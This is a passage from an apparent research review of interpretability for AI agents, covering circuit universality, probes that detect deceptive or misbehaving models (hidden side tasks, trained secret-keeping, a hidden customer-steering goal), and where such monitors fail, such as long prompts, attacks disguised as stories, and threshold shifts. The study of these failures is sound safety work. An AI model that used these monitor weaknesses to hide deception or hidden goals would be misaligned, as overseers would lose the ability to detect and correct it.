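Trott considers function the minimum requirement. Matches in the other senses make it more convincing that two models share a mechanism.

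His Pythia experiment covered four sizes of model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each size. He gave them ordinary English stories at 16 stages of training and scored every attention head by how much it attended to the previous token:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n.

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of head h's attention that goes from token i to the token before it. A head that attends only to the previous token scores 1.

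The timing matched so closely that a single curve, which depended only on the amount of training, explained 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Over training, the scores of two models had an average correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they were different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence than the shared timing of the rise, because any two curves that start low and rise once will be highly correlated.

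The heads' position varied even among the smallest models, where they tended to form in layer 3 for some random starting points and layer 4 for others. A tool that reads one fixed location could therefore fail on a model that differs from the original only in its random starting point. Positions varied even more between models of different sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the model's predictions, so the study does not establish that heads in different models do the same job.

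### Circuits that researchers found again

Most work on larger circuits uses short prompts with a fixed format. A well-known example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit of attention heads that completes such prompts in GPT-2 Small. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

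In 2024, Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits for simple tasks through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. Trott notes that the circuits developed along similar paths in small and large models. The attention heads that performed a particular function could change during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

Merullo and colleagues found the circuit for names again in the larger GPT-2 Medium, which used about 78% of the same heads to answer questions about the colours of objects in a list. This is some of the best evidence that a mechanism found in one task can matter in another. However, both tasks require the model to pick the right item from a short list and copy it, so they are much more alike than a maze and a code repository.

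In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, chooses the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. The standard interpretability tools still worked at this size and identified a small set of important components. Some attention heads seemed to track an answer's place in the list, but this only partly explained their behaviour when the team replaced the usual letters with random ones.

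Chughtai and colleagues tested universality in tiny networks that learned group operations, such as combining rotations. All the networks used the same general algorithm, but the version each one learned and the order in which its parts developed varied arbitrarily. Universality may often be partial in this way, in which case researchers could predict the range of solutions a new model might use but would still have to examine the model to find out which one it has.

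These studies date from 2022 to 2024, and all their models except Chinchilla are tiny compared with those that run agents today. The studies are good evidence that simple circuits recur across training runs and model sizes, but a current model may have learned other ways to do the same tasks.

### When agreement with a published circuit proves little

AI systems can now do much of this analysis, which should make it easier to look for known circuits in new models. But Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, show that judging such systems by whether they reach the published answer is risky. They built a research agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits. The agent designed its own experiments and described what each component did, and its descriptions often matched those of the human researchers.

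Some of this agreement may have come from memory. When the team asked Claude about the circuit for names, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. It could also guess a plausible algorithm for another task. In its analyses, Claude did not mention recognising the task and mostly avoided the original terminology, so a reader would not easily have noticed that it might be relying on memory.

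To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed scrambled data into the results Claude received. Its accuracy hardly changed with moderate noise but fell substantially once more than about 70% of the data was scrambled. Memory therefore can't fully explain Claude's accuracy, though it may have helped Claude cope with the moderate noise.

The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Tigges and colleagues labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An AI system that copied the published label would have scored better than one that reported what the head usually does.

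Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a published answer to compare against. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They used this to score how well researchers had grouped heads by function, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groupings therefore reflect some real similarity in function, but the boundaries between groups are blurry. Anyone who claims that a circuit recurs in a new model should run a test like this, or edit the circuit and check the effect, instead of relying on a matching description.

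### From tokens to goals and plans

The mechanisms that recur most reliably are simple operations on tokens, such as attending to the previous token or copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, as induction heads do. Researchers can define these operations the same way for every model, so matches are easy to recognise.

Plans are much harder to compare. In Sokoban, a plan is a direction for each square, and the DRC has a place in its activations for every square. A coding agent's plan might be to reproduce a bug, find its cause and write a test. Such plans have no fixed list of possible steps and no obvious place in the model. Researchers have to guess the right labels, and in Othello a slightly wrong choice of labels was enough to hide a simple representation.

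A language model agent can also write down its plan, whereas the Sokoban network has to keep its plan in its activations. In the maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues, changing the agent's written reasoning affected its moves far more than changing its activations did. The Sokoban network's plan channels may therefore have no close equivalent in an agent that reasons in text, although one could develop in models that do more of their reasoning unwritten.

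A coding agent probably uses something like an induction head when it copies a file name from an error message into its next command. Understanding that head would help explain how the agent copied the name correctly, but not why it decided to edit that file.

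## Whether a probe fitted in one setting works in another

A probe used to monitor agents needs to work on tasks outside its training data. Most tests so far concern deception, and their results range from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, used a typical recipe on Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation:

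1. Collect labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and set aside 20% for testing.
2. Run the model on every example and record its activations after layer 20 for the last ten tokens.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Score the examples that were set aside.

The logistic regression computes a probability p = σ(w · x + b), where x is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Fitting adjusts w and b until dishonest examples mostly get a high p and honest ones a low p. To use the probe as a detector, researchers also choose a threshold for p, often one that 1% of honest examples exceed. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can keep a high AUROC in a new setting while its old threshold flags far too many examples or almost none.

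This procedure can't distinguish the property the researchers intended from another that always accompanies it in the training data. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first is 1 when an answer is dishonest, the second is 1 when it is long, and each is 0 otherwise. If every dishonest answer in the training data is long and every honest one is short, the two numbers are always equal, and standard fitting gives them equal weight. The probe classifies the held-out examples perfectly because dishonesty and length coincide there too. In a new setting, it gives a long honest answer the same score as a short dishonest one.

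Real datasets contain such shortcuts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. An ordinary probe on this dataset also responded most strongly to punctuation.

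Researchers can balance their data for differences such as length, topic and wording, but only for the ones they think of. Testing the probe on data from another source is a better check, because an accidental pattern is less likely to appear in both datasets.

### From simple lies to a game

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on simple pairs of examples, in which prompts told a model to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on more elaborate deception, such as role-play and insider trading. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, write that the original study reported a detection rate of 96% or more with 1% false alarms. When they repeated the work, they could match this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, but the described method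 used the average score of each response. With the threshold corrected, the same probe's detection rate fell to 73.2%.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried a similar transfer, from simple data to a text version of the game Among Us. Five crewmates do jobs on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without being caught, and the players meet to discuss whom to vote out. The models got the rules but no advice on how to deceive. The researchers trained probes on examples that told Phi-4 to pretend to be honest or dishonest, then tested the probes on its play. The AUROC was 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, which also covers true statements meant to mislead.

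The probe transferred impressively from one-line instructions to a game with many steps, but it may detect less than the 0.99 suggests. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the deception labels knowing each player's role, and the labels closely matched whether the player was an impostor. The impostor's prompt also states its role, so the probe might recognise impostors without recognising when they deceive. It also responded to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

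The same probes failed on TruthfulQA, a set of true and false answers with no instruction to be dishonest. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest this is because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone when it reads a false answer. When they gave it the start of a false answer, its continuation often moved back towards the truth. If they are right, the probes detect something closer to an intention to mislead than to falsehood, and would miss an agent that reports a wrong result in good faith.

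Ten SAE features were also tested on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. A feature labelled as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception scored 0.851. But four other honesty features scored exactly 0.5, and a feature for "contexts involving deception" scored 0.182, so it was more active for crewmates. The labels were therefore a poor guide to which features would work as detectors. Steering with the best features did not make impostors more honest, because it changed nothing when weak and produced nonsense when strong.

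Probes trained on the game also worked on some other datasets, but those datasets consisted of questions and short prompts. The study did not test the probes on agents that do real work. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say deception in the game may work differently from deception elsewhere.

### From artificial examples to agents with tools

In the closest test of that kind, *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. About half contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. Most of the transcripts were existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. Some came from games of Among Us. The researchers balanced the two classes and controlled for length and number of messages.

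The researchers then tested the probes on agents using software tools in two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After every step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They filled in "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer, and used the difference between the probe's two scores. This cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as an alarming topic.

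The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was much larger when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. At that threshold, the best probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor built on the large model Kimi K3.

Probe performance kept improving as the training data grew from 3,000 examples to the full set. It also depended on the kind of probe. With Kimi K3 as the agent, probes that combined information across many tokens and layers scored 0.98, while a set of ordinary linear probes scored 0.89.

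This is the best evidence so far that a probe fitted on mostly artificial data can work on realistic agent tasks, but several things made the test easier than deployment. The agents had been told to misbehave, and their activations could reflect that instruction, which the text monitors never saw. The instruction can't explain the whole result, because the harmless steps included steps the same agents took before starting the side task. The researchers also set the 1% thresholds using harmless steps from the benchmarks themselves. On BashArena they asked specifically about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions led to false alarms in long runs. A company wouldn't know in advance which kind of misbehaviour to ask about, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say false alarms may be a problem in real deployments.

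*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe can have this problem despite a high AUROC. Its linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by tool-using agents. With a threshold that 2% of neutral turns exceeded, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. With a stricter threshold that 1% exceeded, it caught only 18.9%. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the finished transcripts. The probe could therefore use only information in the text, not Gemini's internal representations.

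Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, studied the more routine question of whether the next step needs a tool. They trained probes on SAE features from GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B, recorded just before each action in NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset. On new steps from this dataset, the probes were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. They then tested the unchanged probes on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate benchmark of tool use, where the probes matched the correct answers 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma.

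The probes probably scored higher on the new benchmark because of its mix of steps, since a probe would not be expected to work better on an unfamiliar benchmark. The error rates that Tatsat and Shater give for the two agents imply that about 88% of the steps in the new benchmark needed a tool, compared with about half in Nemotron. Always predicting that a tool was needed would therefore match the GPT-OSS probe's accuracy on the new benchmark and beat the Gemma probe's. Some of what the probes learned may still have transferred, but these accuracy figures are not evidence that it did.

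A second probe sorted upcoming tool calls by risk. It was right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS on Nemotron, where 89% of the calls were low-risk, and it caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. Tatsat and Shater found that it transferred less well than the first probe, partly because the two datasets use different tools and need different definitions of risk. Probes on raw activations were more accurate than SAE probes on Nemotron, but Tatsat and Shater kept the SAEs because a reviewer can see which features led to a warning.

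### Lies that probes miss

Lie detectors have done poorly in other tests. In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models had been prompted or trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues report that linear probes and detectors based on a model's answers to unrelated questions both performed near chance in many of its settings.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examined one such transfer more closely. They first tested probes on 31 models prompted to lie, and the probes generally did better on more capable models. They then trained models to keep a secret. One, for example, treated the user as female by choosing feminine French word endings, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

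They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left alone, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The AUROC of Apollo's probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but its threshold, set on ordinary requests, had become almost useless. A model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies in which the secret was visible in the reasoning.

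Apollo's probe also did poorly when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the secret about gender, so it seems to have had trouble detecting that kind of lie. The other probe did well on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its drop in performance. Further training can change the activations a probe reads, even when the model's behaviour looks the same.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of these secretive models and one of their own, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. Their larger dataset and more complex probes may explain the improvement, though they also fitted a separate probe for each model. A much simpler method did equally well. They asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two replies. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908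 for their most complex probe.

The researchers' own model had a hidden goal of steering business customers to a fictional cloud company. With the threshold set to give a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to those customers. When the same model denied the goal to users of the free service, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The model had been trained to behave normally with free users, so it may not internally represent itself as having the goal when talking to them.

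### The trouble with labelling deception

It is hard to say whether those free-tier denials were lies, and anyone who tests a lie detector faces the same problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

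One difficulty is that a deceptive act may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives a predator but probably has no plan to change what the predator thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have no plan to change what Alice believes. To find out, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts.

Role-play is another difficulty. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, which the model may treat as a request to play a character. Among Us has this problem, since impostors can hardly win without deceiving the other players. A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true, so that a false answer is not a lie.

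Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. One is to detect false statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this with training data in which the evidence against each false statement usually appears earlier in the transcript. Another is to look for intentions in a model's reasoning, as long as models continue to write it down. Smith and colleagues think such approaches help but are not enough by themselves.

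Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test cases therefore include only lies that some method can already detect, and the lies that matter most could be harder to detect.

This objection makes both good and bad results harder to interpret. A detector may score well because it recognises role-play, or badly because some statements labelled as lies were sincere. The objection matters less for events that researchers can check, such as whether an agent deleted a file or whether the code passes its tests.

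### When a direction changes its meaning

Even if a probe's training labels are correct, the direction it finds in the activations may mean something different in another context. Some researchers hoped SAE features would be more stable, since each is supposed to stand for one concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with 113 classification tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. For eight tasks, they also made a shifted test set, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On these sets, ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better overall than SAE probes.

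On one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded more weakly to all of them than to English, and not at all to French. The feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English text but much too broad. Dropping the features that looked irrelevant to a task helped only a little, so the main problem was that the relevant features did not transfer.

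Changing the language is an obvious shift, and a company could test for it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a direction can reverse within one conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with known answers and fitted a probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They then measured how well it did so at each point in a conversation:

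margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is the correct answer and aᵢ⁻ is the incorrect one. The margin is positive if the probe scores the correct answers higher overall, and negative if it scores the incorrect ones higher.

The margin turned negative after the user declared it "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. This suggested that the probe had learned to identify the expected answer rather than the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that tracked the truth in both cases.

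The improved probe still reversed in other conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin became negative on questions about those topics but stayed roughly the same on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. A team that checked its probe only with general questions would have concluded that it still worked.

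The model's answers changed too, and its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero over the conversation. A lie detector that checks for a mismatch between the model's answers and what it represents as true would probably not have flagged these answers, because both had changed together.

The reversal seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The margin moved much less after the model wrote a science-fiction story on a similar theme. Conversations written by another model had the same effect as the model's own.

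If agents work similarly, a coding agent that has defended a wrong diagnosis for many steps might come to represent it as true. This is speculation, since the study tested no agents and only a few conversations, most of them chosen for their strange role-play. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so tests on small models could miss it.

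### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had to deal with such shifts in a commercial product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes their probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for real users. The probes read users' requests, not an agent's actions, but the study is unusually useful because it reports errors separately for each kind of shift.

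The team chose each probe's threshold on one set of data and tested it on others, giving false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as missed attacks. The test prompts included attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code, attacks that emerged over several turns, and known jailbreaks, which are changes to a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards. In another set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised each attack as part of a story. The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed:

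| Classifier | Short prompts | Long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
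| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Longer prompts hurt the probes' performance the most. The simple linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful passage barely raises the score of a long prompt. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 999,900 score zero, the average is 0.001. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still missed most attacks in long prompts.

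The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one:

score = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t.

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its weight. In the example above, the highest average is 10, however long the prompt is. This probe, trained only on short prompts, caught 97% of the attacks in long ones. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well, but its training cost 22 times as much.

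Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, which have more chances to contain a harmless passage that scores high. The rolling-window probe flagged only 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but an ordinary attention probe flagged 44% when scored by its highest-scoring tokens alone. The same trade-off applies to probes for long agent runs.

The rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42.5% of the attacks disguised as stories, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A company could use the transport rule and separate error rates like these to estimate the overall error rate for its own mix of prompts, but only for kinds of attack it has already tested.

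Combining the probe with a language model gave the best results. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, though the difference was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Running the probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model on every prompt.

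### When bad steps are rare

Most tests of probes contain many examples of bad behavior, often as many as of good behavior. In deployment, nearly all of an agent's steps may be harmless, and then most of a probe's alarms will be false even if its false-alarm rate is low.

Suppose a probe catches 90% of bad steps, gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and one step in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million steps:

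| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, or about 0.9%. In general, if d is the share of bad steps that the probe catches, f is its false-alarm rate and r is the share of steps that are bad, the share of correct alarms is:

dr / (dr + f(1 − r)).

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be correct. Researchers need tens of thousands of harmless steps to measure a rate that low. A small shift between settings could also multiply the rate many times while barely changing AUROC.

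False alarms also add up over a run. The coding agents that Silva and colleagues studied took a median of 52 steps. If each harmless step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 41% of harmless runs of that length would have at least one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so they would affect fewer runs but interrupt some users repeatedly.

A probe with this many false alarms can still be useful if its alarms are easy to check. Suppose a second monitor confirms 90% of the correct alarms and rejects 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 45% are correct. But this assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both monitors flag the same harmless steps, such as a security engineer's legitimate test of a password system, the second will reject far fewer false alarms.

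## Whether current methods can explain failures that build up over many steps

A monitor can flag a bad step without revealing where the agent went wrong. The mistake may have happened dozens of steps earlier, and every step in between may have been sensible given that mistake. Aghzal and colleagues have such failures in mind when they say that long runs violate the assumptions of localizability, stationarity and a closed system.

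### A wrong click that surfaces six steps later

Suppose a customer asks a web agent to buy a battery for her 2024 Nimbus laptop (an invented example):

1. The agent searches a shop for "Nimbus battery".
2. The results list batteries for a 2021 model and a 2024 model, and the agent opens the 2021 page.
3. Over the next five steps, it sorts the batteries by price, opens the cheapest, adds it to the basket, enters the address and goes to the checkout.
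4. At step 8, the shop rejects the order because the battery does not fit the laptop registered to the customer's account.

Localizability fails first. At step 8, the agent is just reading an error message, so searching there for the few responsible components would only show how the model handles errors. The choice at step 2 may have depended on the customer's wording, the order of the results and the agent's own earlier reasoning, and there is no obvious way to tell which of these mattered.

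Patching needs a stable baseline (stationarity), which is gone soon after step 2. An agent that opened the 2024 page would see different batteries, prices and buttons from then on. By step 8, copying activations from that run would carry over all of these differences along with the original choice.

The system is not closed either, because the outcome depends on the shop. If the shop did not check compatibility, the order would go through. The activations up to the checkout would be the same whether or not the shop checked, so no one could tell from them which order would fail.

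These problems are smaller once a researcher knows that step 2 matters. The model's input at any step is a fixed piece of text, so the researcher can save it, swap the two search results and compare the activations with everything else unchanged. Finding the step that matters is harder, particularly in a coding run of 50 steps or more. The closed-system problem affects predictions more than explanations, because the agent's reason for opening the wrong page doesn't depend on what the shop did later.

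### Malformed commands and mistaken plans

Aghzal and colleagues illustrate surface-level failures with an agent that tries to click on a Hong Kong tour but leaves the closing parenthesis out of the command. Researchers have isolated the mechanisms behind many such errors.

Failures that build up over many steps can occur without any visible error. For example, an agent is asked for Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics from espn.com. It searches Google for his Portugal statistics, clicks on his name and lands on Wikipedia. The search and the click both work, but they take the agent to the wrong website.

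A failure like this can start with one bad decision, as in the battery example, or build up gradually, as when an agent drifts away from its goal. The difference matters for interpretability because a gradual failure may have no decisive step to find. Aghzal and colleagues say that their two categories are imprecise and some failures will fall between them.

### A web agent that invents buttons

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on live websites to see how much existing interpretability tools can explain. At each step, the agent received the task, a simplified description of the page, a list of available actions and up to three of its previous steps. It had to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list. It took 2,071 actions in 300 runs, and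 32.6% of them were not on the list. The paper calls these hallucinated actions.

In one run, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which was not on the list. It could have clicked the "Shop" link instead.

The team used the logit lens, which shows what word the model would produce if its computation stopped at a given layer. Before hallucinated actions, the late layers settled on general words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", often after producing the Chinese word for "search". Before valid actions, they settled on names from the page. In the hallucinated cases, the model seems to have selected an action without taking into account whether the page allowed it.

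This is why the team used these errors in its earlier paper to illustrate trajectory-level failures. But each error is visible in a single output, and a simple program could catch it by comparing the action with the list. The definition also covers miscopied names, so some of the 32.6% may be surface-level failures. Runs lasted at most ten steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence about single bad decisions on real websites than about failures that build up over time.

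### The search for responsible components

Each layer of the model contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Earlier work had traced some hallucinations to feed-forward networks overshadowing attention heads. Aghzal and colleagues looked for the same pattern. They started from valid actions and disturbed one component at a time, either multiplying a feed-forward network's output by ten or adding random noise to an attention head.

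Most components had little effect when changed. When a change did break an action, the result was usually nonsense such as "VAR-1000000000" rather than a plausible button that wasn't on the page. The team concluded that no single component contributes much to the decision. However, multiplying a component's output by ten pushes activations far outside their normal range, so even a component that matters might produce nonsense. And if several heads do the same job, adding noise to one may change nothing.

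The team then changed groups of components together, testing more than 40 settings overall. The best setting tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of the feed-forward networks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Picking the best of so many settings tends to make the result look slightly better than it is.

### The action list and the agent's history

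To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the team took cases where the model wrote "Search" and scrambled one part of the input with noise. Scrambling the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while scrambling the task description or the start of the element's name left it near 0.68.

They next restored the original activations one place at a time. When the list had been scrambled, the largest recovery was 0.36, at layer 27, but that is the model's last layer, so restoring it nearly puts the original answer back. The drop caused by the scrambling is more informative because it shows that the list matters, though not which property of the list leads the model to invent a button.

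Valid actions gave a clearer result. In half of them, the agent had already used the same element name at an earlier step, and scrambling the list did not change its choice because it could recover the name from its history. When the list was the only source of the name, scrambling it did change the choice. Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence against localizability, since the input that matters varies from case to case. The result also suggests that the model produces valid actions simply by copying the name from wherever it appears. Induction heads can do this kind of copying, so they would be a good place to look for the mechanism.

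The team also tried to build matched pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list and letting it choose again. The agent hallucinated in 38% of cases and picked another valid action in the rest. At the next step, the original and edited runs chose the same element only 28% of the time, and their pages shared about half their words, which rules out a simple comparison of later steps. But in the cases where the agent hallucinated, the two prompts at the first step differed by only one list entry, so these pairs look usable for patching at that step.

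### Reading and steering the choice

Probes were more successful. A linear probe on layer 18 predicted hallucinated actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Aghzal and colleagues infer that the model had already committed to the wrong action. But the model may only have been at high risk of choosing one, for example because the task called for a search box and the page had none. Sampling several answers to the same prompt would help distinguish these possibilities. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same every time, so if the answers vary, those activations cannot contain a final decision.

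The team then used a probe's weights for steering. The direction was:

v = −(w / σ) / ‖w / σ‖.

Here w holds the probe's weights, and σ holds the standard deviation of each activation in the training data. The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions. They added v to the activations at strengths from 10 to 80. At layer 17, just as the agent began to name an element, a strength of 40 fixed 85.4% of hallucinated actions and broke 7.0% of valid ones. A strength of 80 fixed no hallucinated actions and broke 96.9% of valid ones.

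The same direction worked less well when the team rewrote the action list as a numbered list instead of JSON, a common data format. The next table converts each result into the number of hallucinated actions expected per 1,000, assuming that 326 would be hallucinated without any intervention:

| Intervention | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Hallucinated actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
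| None | – | – | 326 |
| Best combination of components | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| Attention heads tripled in layers 22 and 27 | 5.9% | 27.6% | 493 |
| Steering, original format | 85.4% | 7.0% | 95 |
| Steering, numbered list | 58.1% | 7.0% | 184 |

The steering percentages are consistent with 35 successes out of 41 hallucinated actions in the original prompt format and 18 out of 31 in the new one. These samples are small, but chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The steering direction apparently mixes something useful with details of the prompt's format. A company that changed its prompt template would need to retest the steering.

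Even after the format change, steering worked far better here than in the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, where it did no better than steering in a random direction. The two experiments used different models, tasks and methods, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. But someone who had seen only the maze result would have underestimated how well steering works on real websites.

The team learned nothing useful from its SAE. It had 131,072 features, and the ten that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The team suspects this is because the SAE was trained on ordinary text, but the choice of layer may also be responsible. They applied the SAE to layer 27 because patching had its largest effect there, but their best probes and steering directions came from layers 17 and 18.

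### What the failed searches rule out

On the project's web page, Aghzal and colleagues describe the 8.9% result as their best intervention, which overlooks their own steering result. They acknowledge that they studied one model and one kind of task with only some of the available tools, and they don't claim that no other method could do better. They found in earlier work that even the most capable models sometimes invent page elements, so the error is not limited to small models, though its cause may differ in more capable ones.

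The component tests came from work on tasks with a single answer. Their failure is good evidence that this method does not transfer to the web agent. It is much weaker evidence that no short explanation exists, because a computation can involve many components and still have a short description. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, 59 channels stored the plan, yet they could describe how the network built it in four steps. The steering result also suggests that a short explanation may exist for the web agent, since one direction in one layer strongly influenced its choice.

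Most attribution methods explain only the next token. Ren (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, instead starts from whether the final result of a chain of reasoning is correct and traces that signal back through the whole chain. This method identified small, concentrated sets of components associated with particular reasoning behaviours, and changing those components strengthened or weakened the behaviours. But a model that reasons alone receives no new web pages or error messages along the way, so the method has not yet been tested in the changing environments that make agents difficult to explain.

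### Following a coding agent over time

Silva and colleagues came closer to tracking an agent's internal states through a whole run. In 22,714 runs on software tasks, they trained probes to predict whether the code would pass its tests some number of steps later. The AUROC for one of their two models, Laguna-XS.2, fell as the probes looked further ahead:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
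|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

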